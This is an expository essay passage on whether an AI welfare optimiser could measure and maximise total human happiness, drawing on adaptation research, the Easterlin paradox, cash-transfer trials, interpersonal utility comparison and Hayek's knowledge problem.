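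Set-point theory generalises the idea by holding that every person has a characteristic level of happiness, set largely by genes and temperament, and that good and bad events move them away from it only for a while. David Lykken and Auke Tellegen, who studied twins in Minnesota, suggested in 1996 that trying to be happier might be as futile as trying to be taller.

The comparison with height is less discouraging than it sounds, because average height rose by several centimetres in many countries during the twentieth century as food and health care improved. This happened even though genes account for most of the differences in height among people who grow up in similar conditions. Heritability measures how far genes explain the differences between people in their current conditions, so it doesn't limit what better conditions could do for all of them. An optimiser might also try to move the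 set point directly by acting on the brain, though that could raise people's happiness scores without giving them good lives.

A proper test of set-point theory follows the same people before and after an event. Richard Lucas and colleagues did this in 2004, using 15 years of annual interviews with more than 24,000 Germans. People who lost their jobs became less satisfied with life, and on average did not fully return to their earlier level even after finding new work. In 2007 Lucas used German and British surveys to follow people who became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the survey and the severity of the disability, and recovered little afterwards. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary from person to person.) Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found more recovery after disability in British data, but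 only about 30% to 50% of the initial fall.

People adapt to some events much more completely. In the German survey, newly married people were happier around the time of the wedding, but on average returned to roughly their earlier level within a few years. The benefit of winning money seems to last longer. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini reported in 2020 that Swedes who won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives more than a decade later, although the effect on day-to-day happiness was smaller. These differences are useful to an optimiser because, if people recover only partly from unemployment or disability, preventing one case does good for many years.

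Even if people adapted completely, W could still rise, because it depends on how long people live as well as how happy they are at any moment. Suppose everyone always returned to a level of 6, on a scale where 0 is no better or worse than not existing. A treatment that let someone live to 80 instead of 50 would add 180 units to the total, even though that person was never happier than before. Temporary gains also add to the total. A benefit that starts at 1 unit a year and halves each year adds 2 units altogether (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on).

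### The Easterlin paradox

If comparison and adaptation were as strong as the sceptic believes, economic growth should leave average happiness unchanged. In a 1974 article, Richard Easterlin found that incomes in various countries had risen while reported well-being had not, as Reason's *Can Money Buy Happiness?* recounts. Yet within each country, richer people reported being happier than poorer people. This combination became known as the Easterlin paradox.

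In 2008, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers used data from many more countries to challenge the Easterlin paradox, the claim that economic growth does not raise a country's average happiness. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, and that income and satisfaction were about as strongly related between countries as within them. They also found that satisfaction had tended to rise as countries grew richer. Japan had long been a favourite example of growth without happiness, but they showed that changes in the wording of the Japanese survey questions had hidden an increase. The United States remained an exception, since its average happiness had not risen despite decades of growth.

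Easterlin replied that happiness and income rise and fall together in booms and recessions, but that the link disappears over periods of ten years or more. The disagreement has lasted partly because the effect is hard to detect. Suppose doubling a country's income raises average happiness by half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. At 2% growth a year, income doubles in about 35 years, so happiness would rise by about 0.014 points a year. A recession, an election or a change in the order of the survey questions could easily hide a trend that small.

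More recent research has focused on whether money stops mattering once people have enough of it. Semafor's *Money can buy you happiness* describes how Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that happiness rose with income only up to about 75,000 dollars a year, but Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit in 2021. Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together to find out why their results differed, and concluded that happiness keeps rising with income even among the rich, except in an unhappy minority for whom it levels off.

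A further study by Killingsworth used about 1.7 million reports from more than 33,000 American workers during their daily lives, according to Wharton Magazine's *How Income Equality Makes Everyone Happy*. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Income Inequality in America Is Hurting Collective Happiness* explains that a 10% pay rise predicted the same gain in happiness at any income. This is the logarithmic pattern again, so an extra 10,000 dollars would raise the happiness of someone who earns 25,000 about seven times as much as that of someone who earns 200,000.

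None of this answers Easterlin's question, because Killingsworth compared people at different incomes. The curve would look the same if only relative income mattered, since dividing everyone's income in a given year by the same mean just shifts the curve up or down. An optimiser can use the pattern to work out who would benefit most from a given sum, but finding out whether everyone can gain at once requires comparing whole populations.

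### How far apart countries are

The World Happiness Report compares countries by asking people to rate their lives from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. In the 2026 edition, Finland came first with an average of 7.764 and Afghanistan last with 1.446 (Guinness World Records, *Happiest country*). The scores average answers from 2023 to 2025 (Happier Lives Institute, *World Happiness Report 2026*, 2026), so one unusual year cannot explain the gap.

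If happiness depended only on how people compared themselves with their compatriots, a gap of more than six points between Finns and Afghans would be very surprising, because every country has people above and below its own average. Complete adaptation wouldn't produce that gap either, unless the two groups had very different set points. Evidence from migration makes that unlikely. The 2018 World Happiness Report compared immigrants with people born in the countries where they settled, and found that countries ranked almost identically by the happiness of either group. Migrants may be unusual people, but they seem to take on much of the happiness level of their new country.

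FOX 13's *World's happiest countries 2026 revealed; here's where US ranks* (2026) reports that happiness has improved in more countries than it has declined. Among people under 25, it was higher in 2023–2025 than in 2006–2010 in 85 of 136 countries, according to Gallup (2026). These changes count against a sceptic who says that people now compare themselves with the whole world, so that Finns are content because Afghans are not. But in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the average for under-25s fell by 0.86 points. These countries are among the richest in the world, so a general lack of money isn't what is making their young people less happy.

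The Dutch sociologist Ruut Veenhoven has used happiness surveys to argue that governments can make large numbers of people happier. In surveys he cites, the average in the United Kingdom was 7.2 out of 10, and fewer than one person in ten answered below the midpoint of the scale. Average happiness rose by half a point over 35 years in Denmark, which was already among the happiest countries, and by 0.7 points in Italy. It fell sharply in Russia after the rouble crisis of the late 1990s, a change that a fixed national temperament could not explain.

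Veenhoven argues that happiness depends mainly on whether people can meet needs that everyone shares, and much less on standards that shift as soon as people reach them. Income, education and occupational prestige together explain less than 5% of the differences in happiness between people in modern nations, and he argues that status would matter more if happiness came mainly from social comparison. Wealth, freedom, the rule of law and a few other social conditions together account for about 75% of the differences in average happiness between countries. Veenhoven also found no relationship between a country's income equality and its average happiness, which is evidence against the idea that levelling incomes would bring large gains.

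These are correlations among a limited number of countries, and the countries that do well on one measure tend to do well on the others, so it is hard to tell which conditions matter, or whether happier populations also find it easier to maintain them. The 2026 report attributed the Nordic countries' lead to wealth, equality, strong welfare systems and long lives, according to DW's *Finland tops happiness index* (2026), but it credited Costa Rica's fourth place to strong social and family ties. The gap between countries shows that people can be much happier than many now are, but even if the exact causes were known, an optimiser might be unable to end a war or make officials honest.

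### What happens when people are given money

Experiments offer the most direct evidence on whether deliberate efforts can raise happiness, because they compare people who received help with similar people who, by chance, did not. Dwyer and Dunn's *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness* (2022) reported on a trial in which anonymous donors gave 10,000 dollars to each of 200 people in seven countries. According to Pinker's *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You?*, the recipients had three months to spend the money. Over six months, the researchers surveyed the recipients and 100 people who had received nothing.

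The recipients became substantially happier than the control group. Those in lower-income countries gained about three times as much as those in higher-income countries, and people with household incomes above $123,000 did not gain noticeably, according to Basic Income Today's *Small study suggests money can buy happiness*. Because the donors were rich, Dwyer and Dunn concluded that the transfer had raised total happiness. The benefit declined with the logarithm of the recipient's income, much as in the earlier example of moving 1,000 from a rich person to a poor one.

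In *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) praise the experiment but warn against drawing conclusions about taxation from it. They point out that people who expect to be taxed may earn less, that people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and that someone who has to pay a tax may feel worse about it than a donor who volunteered. Their most general concern is whether a point on a happiness scale stands for the same amount of happiness at every level, which affects the claim of "three times" as much.

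Smaller sums can have lasting effects on people who are much poorer. Haushofer (2019) analysed a trial in rural Kenya in which 503 families received a single payment of either 404 or 1,525 dollars and another 432 received nothing. Several estimates implied that a 1% rise in income improved measured psychological well-being by about 1%. Kilburn, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Paying for Happiness*, followed 3,365 very poor households in Malawi, where the government had introduced regular payments in half of the village clusters. After 17 months, the heads of recipient households were more satisfied with their lives and more hopeful about the future. *Does money buy happiness?* (2018) reports that a Zambian government programme that paid women in poor households raised the share of women who said they were happy by 7.5 percentage points after three years and by 10 after four.

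A trial that pays only some people cannot by itself rule out the sceptic's explanation, because the recipients also move ahead of their neighbours. Johannes Haushofer, James Reisinger and Jeremy Shapiro therefore also studied the neighbours in the Kenyan trial. They found that life satisfaction fell among villagers whose neighbours had received money, by enough to outweigh the recipients' own gain. This is some of the strongest experimental evidence for the zero-sum view. But the effect weakened over time, and the researchers found no similar effect on happiness, stress or depression. The villagers seem to have judged their lives less favourably for a while without feeling worse from day to day.

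An experiment with larger payments in the United States produced gains that faded. Sarah Miller, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues (2024) compared 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois who received 1,000 dollars a month for three years with 2,000 others who received 50 dollars a month. The larger payments reduced stress and mental distress in the first year, but by the second year the difference had disappeared, although the payments continued. One possible reason is that people adapted to the extra money. Another is that the trial began during the Covid pandemic, when extra money may have helped more than usual.

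Other results are mixed too. *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing* cites a meta-analysis in which the benefits of cash shrank after the payments ended. It also describes a programme in Ecuador that improved the development of young children in the poorest families but had no effect on their mothers' mental health, or worsened it. But an optimiser would not have to rely on cash. The Happier Lives Institute compared charities by the number of wellbeing-years they produce per dollar, where one wellbeing-year is a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction for a year. It found that the best charities were hundreds of times more cost-effective than others. If that is even roughly right, a system could raise total happiness considerably by moving existing donations to more cost-effective charities.

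Comparison and adaptation also do little to reduce some benefits of money, such as the survival of a child. Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, studied a later and much larger programme in western Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly gave 1,000 dollars to each of more than 10,500 poor households in randomly chosen villages. The money arrived in three instalments over eight months and equalled about 75% of a typical household's annual spending. The researchers collected records of more than 100,000 births. Among recipient households with a pregnancy during the payment period, deaths before the age of one fell by 48%, or about 19 deaths per thousand births, and deaths before the age of five fell by 45%.

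The researchers also asked how the money had kept children alive. Women in recipient households worked 24 fewer hours a week in the last three months of pregnancy and the first three months after the birth, and the share of births in hospital rose by 45%. Households could not simply have timed their pregnancies to coincide with the money, because mortality fell most in families where the pregnancy had begun before they knew they would be paid. The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and it relies on families' recollections of births and deaths. But the researchers found no difference in mortality between the two groups of households before the programme began.

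The effect disappeared if a household's last payment came before the final three months of pregnancy, probably because the family had already spent the money. An optimiser with data on due dates could therefore have saved more lives with the same budget. The improvement in survival was concentrated among households whose spending rose least, apparently because the mothers had used the money to rest instead of investing it. A system that measured the programme's success by how much richer it made people would have counted those households as failures.

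## Can welfare be measured and added across people?

Every total so far has treated a unit of welfare as worth the same whoever has it. Suppose a change moves person A from 4 to 7 on a ten-point scale and moves person B from 8 to 6. A gains 3 and B loses 2, so the sum rises by 1. But if each of B's points stands for twice as much welfare as each of A's, B's loss is worth 4 of A's points and the sum falls by 1. If one of B's points is worth k of A's, then

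change in W = 3 − 2k

which is positive only when k is below 1.5. An optimiser that has no idea what k is cannot tell whether the change is an improvement.

We can compare total welfare across outcomes without knowing whether A or B is better off. If B marks generously, so that her 8 and 6 correspond to a 5 and a 3 on A's scale, she still loses 2. As long as the same people exist in every outcome, the sum requires comparable units but not comparable levels.

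### Robbins's objection

The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons saw no way to find a number like k. In a passage that Levy and Peart (2016) quote in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, he supposes that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another. Nobody could ever discover this difference if it applied equally to everything. If Ben had the more sensitive mind, he would still choose tea over coffee and work the same hours, because everything good or bad for him would be magnified by the same factor. His attitude to risk wouldn't reveal the difference either. Someone who prefers an even chance of 10 units of welfare or nothing to a certain 4 would also prefer an even chance of 10,000 or nothing to a certain 4,000.

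Lionel Robbins made an influential criticism of welfare economics in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He argued that economists can observe that Ana prefers one thing to another, but cannot establish by observation that her satisfaction is greater than Ben's. Anyone who says it is greater has added a value judgement. In a comment from 1938, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), Robbins recalled the story of a Brahmin who rejected utilitarianism because he thought himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he could not see how to prove him wrong scientifically.

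Robbins was less hostile to comparisons than his reputation suggests. As Mises Wire points out, he did not dismiss them as meaningless. He was willing to count people as equally capable of satisfaction when he thought about politics, and he believed the dispute had few practical consequences. But he denied that economists had discovered this equality. On his view, the people who build an optimiser would have to make a moral choice about k.

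John Harsanyi thought this conceded too much. People have similar nervous systems and react to injury and loss in similar ways, so a claim that one person feels everything a thousand times more strongly than another needs some explanation. This reasoning doesn't show that k is exactly 1, but it makes extreme values implausible.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that use only people's rankings of the options to produce a ranking for society. He wanted a rule that works whatever rankings people have and always produces a complete ranking without cycles. If everyone prefers x to y, society should too. Society's ranking of x and y should depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person should always get their way. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all these conditions.

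Dourado, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, goes through a version with two people. Suppose a village can build a school, a park or a bridge:

- Ana prefers the school to the park and the park to the bridge.
- Ben prefers the bridge to the school and the school to the park.

Both prefer the school to the park, so the school ranks above the park. They disagree about the park and the bridge, so an even-handed rule that uses only their rankings has to treat the two as tied. The same is true of the school and the bridge. But if the school ranks above the park, and the park ties with the bridge, the school should rank above the bridge.

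The contradiction disappears if we know how much is at stake for each of them. If choosing the bridge over the school would add 5 units to Ben's welfare and take 1 from Ana's, we have no reason to call it a tie. Arrow excluded such information because he held that interpersonal comparison "has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*). He assumed from the start that welfare can't be compared between people, so his theorem cannot be evidence for that claim.

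In 1970, Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to find out what information about welfare would avoid the impossibility. The impossibility remains even if we know how strongly each person prefers one option to another on their own scale. To avoid it, welfare must be comparable between people in some way, as the table shows.

| Comparable between people | Changes to the numbers that lose no information | A rule that then meets Arrow's conditions |
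|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stretch and shift each person's scale separately | None |
| Levels | Relabel everyone's scale in the same way, keeping the order | Rank by the worst-off person |
| Units | Stretch every scale by the same factor, and shift each separately | Rank by the sum |
| Zero points | Relabel each scale separately, keeping the order and the zero | Count the people below zero, with one fixed person breaking ties |

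### Harsanyi's theorem and Sen's reply

Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 seems to recover the sum from preferences alone. It concerns preferences between lotteries, such as an even chance of a school or a bridge. Its premises are:

- Each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility. We can then give every outcome a number such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average number.
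- Society's preferences obey the same axioms.
- If everybody prefers one lottery to another, so does society, and if everybody is indifferent, society is too.

Harsanyi proved that society's number for an outcome must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' numbers, plus a constant. Roughly, this is because each person's number for a lottery is the probability-weighted average of their numbers for its possible outcomes, and the same is true of society's number. If society's number depends only on the individuals' numbers, it must therefore be a linear function of them.

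But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Its premises hold whether we count Ben's numbers once or twice, so k is still unknown.

Sen objects that the numbers the theorem adds up describe how people choose between gambles and need not measure how well anyone's life goes. Suppose each person's number is the square root of their welfare. Such people are cautious, and prefer a certain welfare of 3 to an even chance of 8 or 0, although the gamble averages 4. In the earlier choice, two people could have welfare levels of 9 and 1, or 4 each. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is 3 + 1 = 4 for the first option and 2 + 2 = 4 for the second, so society is indifferent between them, even though the first has the higher total welfare. Society therefore does not maximise W, although all the theorem's premises hold.

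Some philosophers, including John Broome, answer that a rational person's choices between gambles are the best measure of how good the outcomes are for them. If they are right, the square-root case cannot arise. But their view is a substantive claim about welfare that Harsanyi's premises don't include.

Peter Diamond challenged the premise about society's preferences in 1967. Suppose there is only one dose of a medicine, and it would help Ana as much as Ben. If society is indifferent about who gets it, the axioms require society to be indifferent between tossing a coin and giving it to Ana. Many people think the coin is fairer. A system that maximises W would have no reason to toss it unless people's welfare depended on having had a fair chance.

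### Partial comparability

Sen also argued that we can compare people's welfare without comparing it exactly. We can be confident, he argued, that the Romans lost more from the burning of Rome than the emperor Nero gained, even if we can't say how much more. If Nero gained 10 units of welfare and 100,000 Romans lost 1 each, total welfare would rise only if one of his units were worth more than 10,000 of theirs.

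His proposal was to consider every plausible value of k and call a change an improvement only if the sum rises for all of them. Suppose one of B's points is worth somewhere between half and twice one of A's:

| Change for A | Change for B | Change in W | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −1 | between +1 and +2.5 | Better |
| +3 | −2 | between −1 and +2 | Open |
| +1 | −3 | between −5 and −0.5 | Worse |

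If k could be any positive number, only Pareto improvements would qualify. As the range of k narrows, the rule can rank more changes, until it gives the same ranking as the plain sum.

Comparisons between large groups can be much more reliable than comparisons between two people. Suppose each person's points on a self-reported welfare scale are equally likely to be worth half a unit of welfare or two units. If one person gains 3 points and another loses 2, there is a one in four chance that total welfare falls. If 10,000 people gain 3 points and another 10,000 lose 2, the expected gain is 12,500 units, with a standard deviation of about 270, so total welfare is almost certain to rise. This works only if the winners' points are worth as much on average as the losers', which would not be true if, for example, the winners came from a culture in which people exaggerate.

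### Does incomparability favour doing nothing?

The sceptic argues that if nobody can compare Ana's gain with Ben's loss, the only changes that count as improvements are Pareto improvements, which make someone better off and nobody worse off. Changes that affect many people almost never qualify, so the sceptic concludes that an optimiser should leave nearly everything as it is.

Refusing to compare welfare across people gives no reason to prefer the default path. A ranking that relies on unanimity is incomplete because it leaves many pairs of options unranked. Moving A from 4 to 7 and B from 8 to 6 is not an improvement by this standard, but neither is moving them back. If the default path had put A at 7 and B at 6, the same argument would have favoured keeping those levels instead. Saying that the default is better would require weighing B's loss against A's gain.

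The sceptic could reply that moving freely between unranked options is dangerous. Suppose the optimiser moves A and B from (4, 8) to (7, 6), and later from (7, 6) to (4, 7). It could not rank the outcomes in either step, but A ends up back at 4 and B has lost a point. Staying at (4, 8) avoids this. So does a less restrictive policy of never choosing an outcome that is worse for someone, and better for nobody, than one the optimiser has already passed up. That policy blocks the second step and permits the first.

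A sceptic might also say that causing a loss is worse than allowing one, or that B has a right to what she has. Either principle would favour inaction in some cases, but these are moral principles that someone might accept even if they could compare welfare perfectly. Incomparability alone supports the much weaker claim that, for many changes, there is no answer to whether they raise the total.

### Ways to choose a unit

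An optimiser could accept the welfare scores people give themselves, but then whoever used the biggest numbers would decide the outcome. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem for moral theories instead of people. A firefighting robot has 99% confidence in a theory under which two rescues score −1 and −2, and 1% confidence in another under which they score −10,000 and −1,000. The weighted totals are −100.99 and −11.98, so the robot chooses the second rescue, even though it is 99% confident in the theory that favours the first. One proposed remedy is to rank options by their median score. For people, a median would prevent anyone from gaining influence by exaggerating, but it would ignore how badly off the worst-off people were.

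Another approach is to put each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1. A person then gains nothing by exaggerating all their numbers by the same factor. But the result can depend on options that nobody would choose. The table gives Ana's and Ben's own numbers for four projects, and the scaled totals with and without the landfill.

| Project | Ana | Ben | Total without landfill | Total with landfill |
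|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Road | 6 | 5 | 1.1 | 1.55 |
| Pool | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Landfill | 5 | −90 | not an option | 0.5 |

Both of them prefer the road to the landfill. Yet including the landfill as an option compresses Ben's other preferences into a tenth of his scale, which changes the best project from the road to the library. Arrow called this method "extremely unsatisfactory" for this reason.

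Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, have found a way around the problem. They set each person's 0 and 1 using only the Pareto frontier, the set of options and lotteries from which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. If uᵢ(x) is person i's number for option x, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are their lowest and highest numbers on the frontier, then

V(x) = the average over everyone of (uᵢ(x) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

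inefficiency of x = the highest available V − V(x)

In the example, the road has a V of 0.55 and an inefficiency of 0, while the library and the pool each have an inefficiency of 0.05. Adding the landfill changes none of these scores, because it isn't on the frontier.

Gonczarowski and Segev derive the measure from six axioms. A Pareto improvement must reduce inefficiency, and swapping people's identities must not change it. A lottery's inefficiency must be the average of its outcomes' inefficiencies. Removing an option must not change the differences in inefficiency between the others, provided that each person's best option and worst option on the frontier remain as good for that person as before. Putting several copies of the society side by side must not change those differences either. At least one option must have zero inefficiency. They prove that only this measure satisfies all six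 axioms, up to the choice of a single unit that applies to every case.

They use the measure to assess a common way of allocating things such as school places without money, in which people choose in a random order. No method that asks people only for rankings and gives them no reason to lie has a worst-case inefficiency more than 28% lower than this one.

The measure needs only people's preferences, but it does not capture how much welfare is at stake. In the case of A and B, if the only options are the change and the default path, each person's scale runs from 0 to 1 between them. Both options then have an inefficiency of 0, so the measure gives the optimiser no basis for choosing between them. With more people and two options on the frontier, the measure amounts to a majority vote. If one option would give four people a slightly better view but three others would die, the measure ranks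 that option higher. Scaling by each person's full range gives the same result.

Dividing by the standard deviation of each person's numbers, instead of the range, gives more weight to people who object strongly to a single option. Suppose there are 100 options, and Ana dislikes one of them and is indifferent among the other 99. The gap between her two levels is about 10 standard deviations. If Ben likes half of the options and dislikes the other half, his gap is 2 standard deviations, so Ana's objection counts about five times as much as his. But if someone added 98 slight variations of the option she dislikes, her advantage would disappear, although her preferences had not changed.

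Willingness to pay is an easily observed common unit, but like the compensation test it measures money instead of welfare. If welfare follows the logarithm of income, an optimiser can roughly correct for this by dividing each amount by the person's income. Suppose someone who earns 100,000 would pay 1,000 for a change, and someone who earns 10,000 would need 200 to accept it. In money, the gain is five times the loss, but after the correction the loss (0.02) is twice the gain (0.01). The correction assumes that the same curve describes both people, the sort of comparison Robbins regarded as a value judgement.

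Measuring welfare in life-satisfaction points avoids the link with income. In a measure such as the wellbeing-year, a one-point rise counts the same for everybody, whether it is from 2 to 3 or from 8 to 9.

### Can relabelling reverse the results?

Surveys often ask people whether they are "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy". Suppose everyone in one group answers "pretty happy", while another group splits evenly between the other two answers. If the answers score 1, 2 and 3, both groups average 2. If they score 1, 2 and 4, the divided group has the higher average, 2.5 against 2. If they score 1, 3 and 4, the uniform group has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. All three sets of scores keep the answers in the right order, so that order alone doesn't determine which group is happier on average.

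Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that this problem affects almost all comparisons of average happiness. Researchers commonly assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve. If one group has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the second group seems happier. Relabelling every level of happiness h as eʰ keeps everybody in the same order, but the averages become about 4.5 for the first group and 3.8 for the second. Unless the two groups have exactly the same spread, some relabelling of this kind will reverse their ranking.

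Without an assumption about the shape of the curve, the requirements are stricter still. One group is certain to have the higher average only if none of its members gave the lowest answer and nobody in the other group gave the highest, and even that isn't enough. In nine well-known areas of happiness research, the data failed the test. An earlier version of Bond and Lang's paper lists some of the affected findings, including the Easterlin paradox and the effect of Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped poor families move to better-off neighbourhoods. Bond and Lang noted in a 2015 presentation that the problem arises even if everyone uses the scale in the same way.

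Critics have replied that a relabelling can be mathematically possible but implausible. *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, by Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), argues that reversals usually require people to use the scale very unevenly. In the example above, the step from 2 to 3 would have to represent more than seven times as much happiness as the step from 0 to 1. Kaiser and Vendrik present evidence that people treat the steps as roughly equal. In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they examined. *The comparability of subjective scales* also rejects Bond and Lang's assumptions.

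People's behaviour offers some independent evidence that the steps on a scale of reported feelings are similar in size. In 2022 Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald compared the reported feelings of about 700,000 people in three countries with their later decisions, such as leaving a job or a partner. The lower the score, the more likely people were to leave, and the relationship was close to a straight line. If a step at one end of the scale meant seven times as much as a step at the other, we would expect a curve, unless people's decisions happened to respond to happiness unevenly in a way that cancelled it out.

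Even if every step on a wellbeing scale is the same size for one person, it may be a different size for another. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2023) tested this by asking about 3,350 people in an online sample to rate things that everyone should rate the same. Their ratings differed substantially, in ways related to characteristics such as age and education. Correcting for these differences changed some standard findings about wellbeing, but not all. Bond and Lang (2016) found signs of a similar problem in data on disability. If happiness followed a bell-shaped distribution among both disabled and non-disabled people, the two groups must have used the scale differently.

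Answers to calibration questions can help an optimiser estimate k. If B's ratings of identical things are twice as spread out as A's, each of B's points probably represents about half as much welfare as each of A's. This correction assumes that people use the scale the same way for their own lives as for other things, and that nobody misreports on purpose.

Lang would prefer governments to watch indicators such as suicide, longevity and illness, according to Medical Xpress (2019). Bond adds that people find a single summary score seductive. Separate indicators are harder to distort by relabelling, because deaths, for example, can be counted without a rating scale. But if a policy prevents some suicides and causes some illness, someone still has to decide how much each matters.

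### AI as a measuring instrument

Nobody could interview everyone affected by every plan, so an optimiser would have to predict most people's welfare. The *Happiness* section of AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's AI Safety Book discusses a "general purpose wellbeing function", which would score any action's effect on human wellbeing. Researchers have already trained models to score short texts and video clips for pleasantness. One model scored a version of the trolley problem in which a train is heading for three people and the narrator can divert it towards one. It gave −4.6 to pulling the lever and −7.9 to not pulling it.

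The scores put the scenarios in the right order, but they don't measure how much more pleasant one is than another. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the text model in 2020 on pairs of scenarios, one of which people had judged more pleasant than the other. With their method, a difference of 3.3 between two scenarios' scores means that the model assigns a probability of about 96% to people finding the higher-scoring one more pleasant. A difference that everyone notices can still be small, so adding up these scores would not give W.

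In another of the book's examples, touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in charger scores −6, worse than the −4.6 for a scenario in which a train hits someone. Amazon's Alexa once suggested this dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old girl. A function that gives these scores could stop an assistant from recommending the challenge, but an optimiser shouldn't use it to trade one harm against another. Hendrycks acknowledges that existing models cover only limited domains. Anyone building a complete function would also have to decide how to weigh present pain against later happiness, how much future people's happiness counts, and how much risk to accept.

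Language models can also predict how people would answer a survey. In 2025 Pat Pataranutaporn, Nattavudh Powdthavee and colleagues gave four models written profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries, and compared the models' estimates of each person's life satisfaction with the person's own answer. The models reproduced broad patterns, such as that richer and healthier people are more satisfied. But ordinary statistical regressions predicted the answers more accurately, and the models made their largest errors in countries that are poorly represented in their training data. Adding information about those countries reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

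Errors of this kind would be especially harmful to an optimiser because they affect whole groups in the same direction, so they don't average out as errors about individuals do. If a model overestimated life satisfaction throughout a poor country by the same amount before and after a change, the error would cancel when the optimiser calculated the gain. But if the model underestimated how much people there gain from clean water, the optimiser would send the water somewhere else. Newer models may predict more accurately, but even if one predicted perfectly that B will answer "6", we still wouldn't know how much welfare each of her points represents.

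## Could the optimiser learn enough, and what have AI planners achieved?

An optimiser can improve on the default path only if it can identify a better option before choosing it. It needed information on how much Ana and Ben would each gain or lose from drilling their well. Planning for a whole society would require information held by millions of people, some of whom would have reasons to mislead the optimiser.

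### Knowledge that nobody has in one place

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known argument that no central planner could gather these facts. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he conceded that if someone knew everybody's preferences and all the available resources, finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic. But he argued that nobody ever knows all this, because the knowledge exists only as scattered and often contradictory fragments in many people's minds.

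Hayek accepted that a committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. He was more concerned with facts about particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamers are about to leave half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. These facts soon go out of date, and they disappear from statistics because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality.

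Suppose a village gives every household 10 litres of water a day, which is the average need. Today Ana needs 14 because her child is ill, and Ben needs only 6 because he is away. The village has enough water, but Ana is 4 litres short and Ben has 4 to spare. If they can trade, Ben sells her the 4 litres, and no official has to know that the child is ill.

Prices do the same for a whole economy. In Hayek's example, a source of tin fails somewhere in the world and the price rises. Thousands of manufacturers then use less tin or switch to substitutes, although hardly any of them know what happened. But prices also depend on how much money people have, so a market can use knowledge efficiently without maximising W.

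### The planners' reply

Hayek was answering economists who thought that a planning board could use prices too. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises had argued that without private ownership, factories and machines would have no market prices, so planners could not work out how best to use them. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that the board could set the prices itself. In Lange's version, it would raise the price of anything in short supply, lower the price of anything in surplus, and repeat until supply matched demand. Hayek objected that a board would adjust its prices much more slowly than traders do. In a 1967 essay, Lange answered that a computer could now solve the supply and demand equations in less than a second.

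A fast computer doesn't help if it has no data on the idle machine. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI could overcome this difficulty as well, by turning unwritten know-how into data that a head office can copy and by allowing a single decision-maker to take in far more information at once.

Their model describes a head office and several local managers, such as those of a café chain. If only the manager can know what her customers like, the chain does better when she owns the café, because she then has more to gain from learning about them. Once head office can obtain that knowledge, central ownership does better if

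λ > (N / K) · (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

N is the number of cafés, and K is the number that head office can keep track of. λ is the factor by which joint control multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the fraction of that value she could secure without head office. With ten cafés and an α of 0.2, the condition is met when λ is above 6.2 if head office can follow only two cafés. If it can follow all ten, the threshold falls to 1.24. Central ownership may also do better at lower values of λ, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

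Some companies centralised such decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. But the company could buy flour at a market price, so it never had to work out what flour was worth to everyone else. A planner that replaced all markets would have no market prices to rely on.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that machines do worse in rare situations and with unusual preferences, but expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves. In a 2023 essay reprinted by Khaleej Times as *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu takes Hayek to imply that even an all-powerful language model could not cope with dispersed information, because some of it can never enter statistics. This goes too far if it means that AI can use only statistics, since language models can also process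 a manager's notes or a customer's spoken complaint. But the argument holds for facts that nobody has recorded and for wishes that people discover only when they face a choice.

Central control may also reduce how much people learn. If head office can copy whatever the café manager learns, she has less reason to learn it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that people might invest less in their own skills, and that economic centralisation could lead to political centralisation. An optimiser of W would have to count both as harms.

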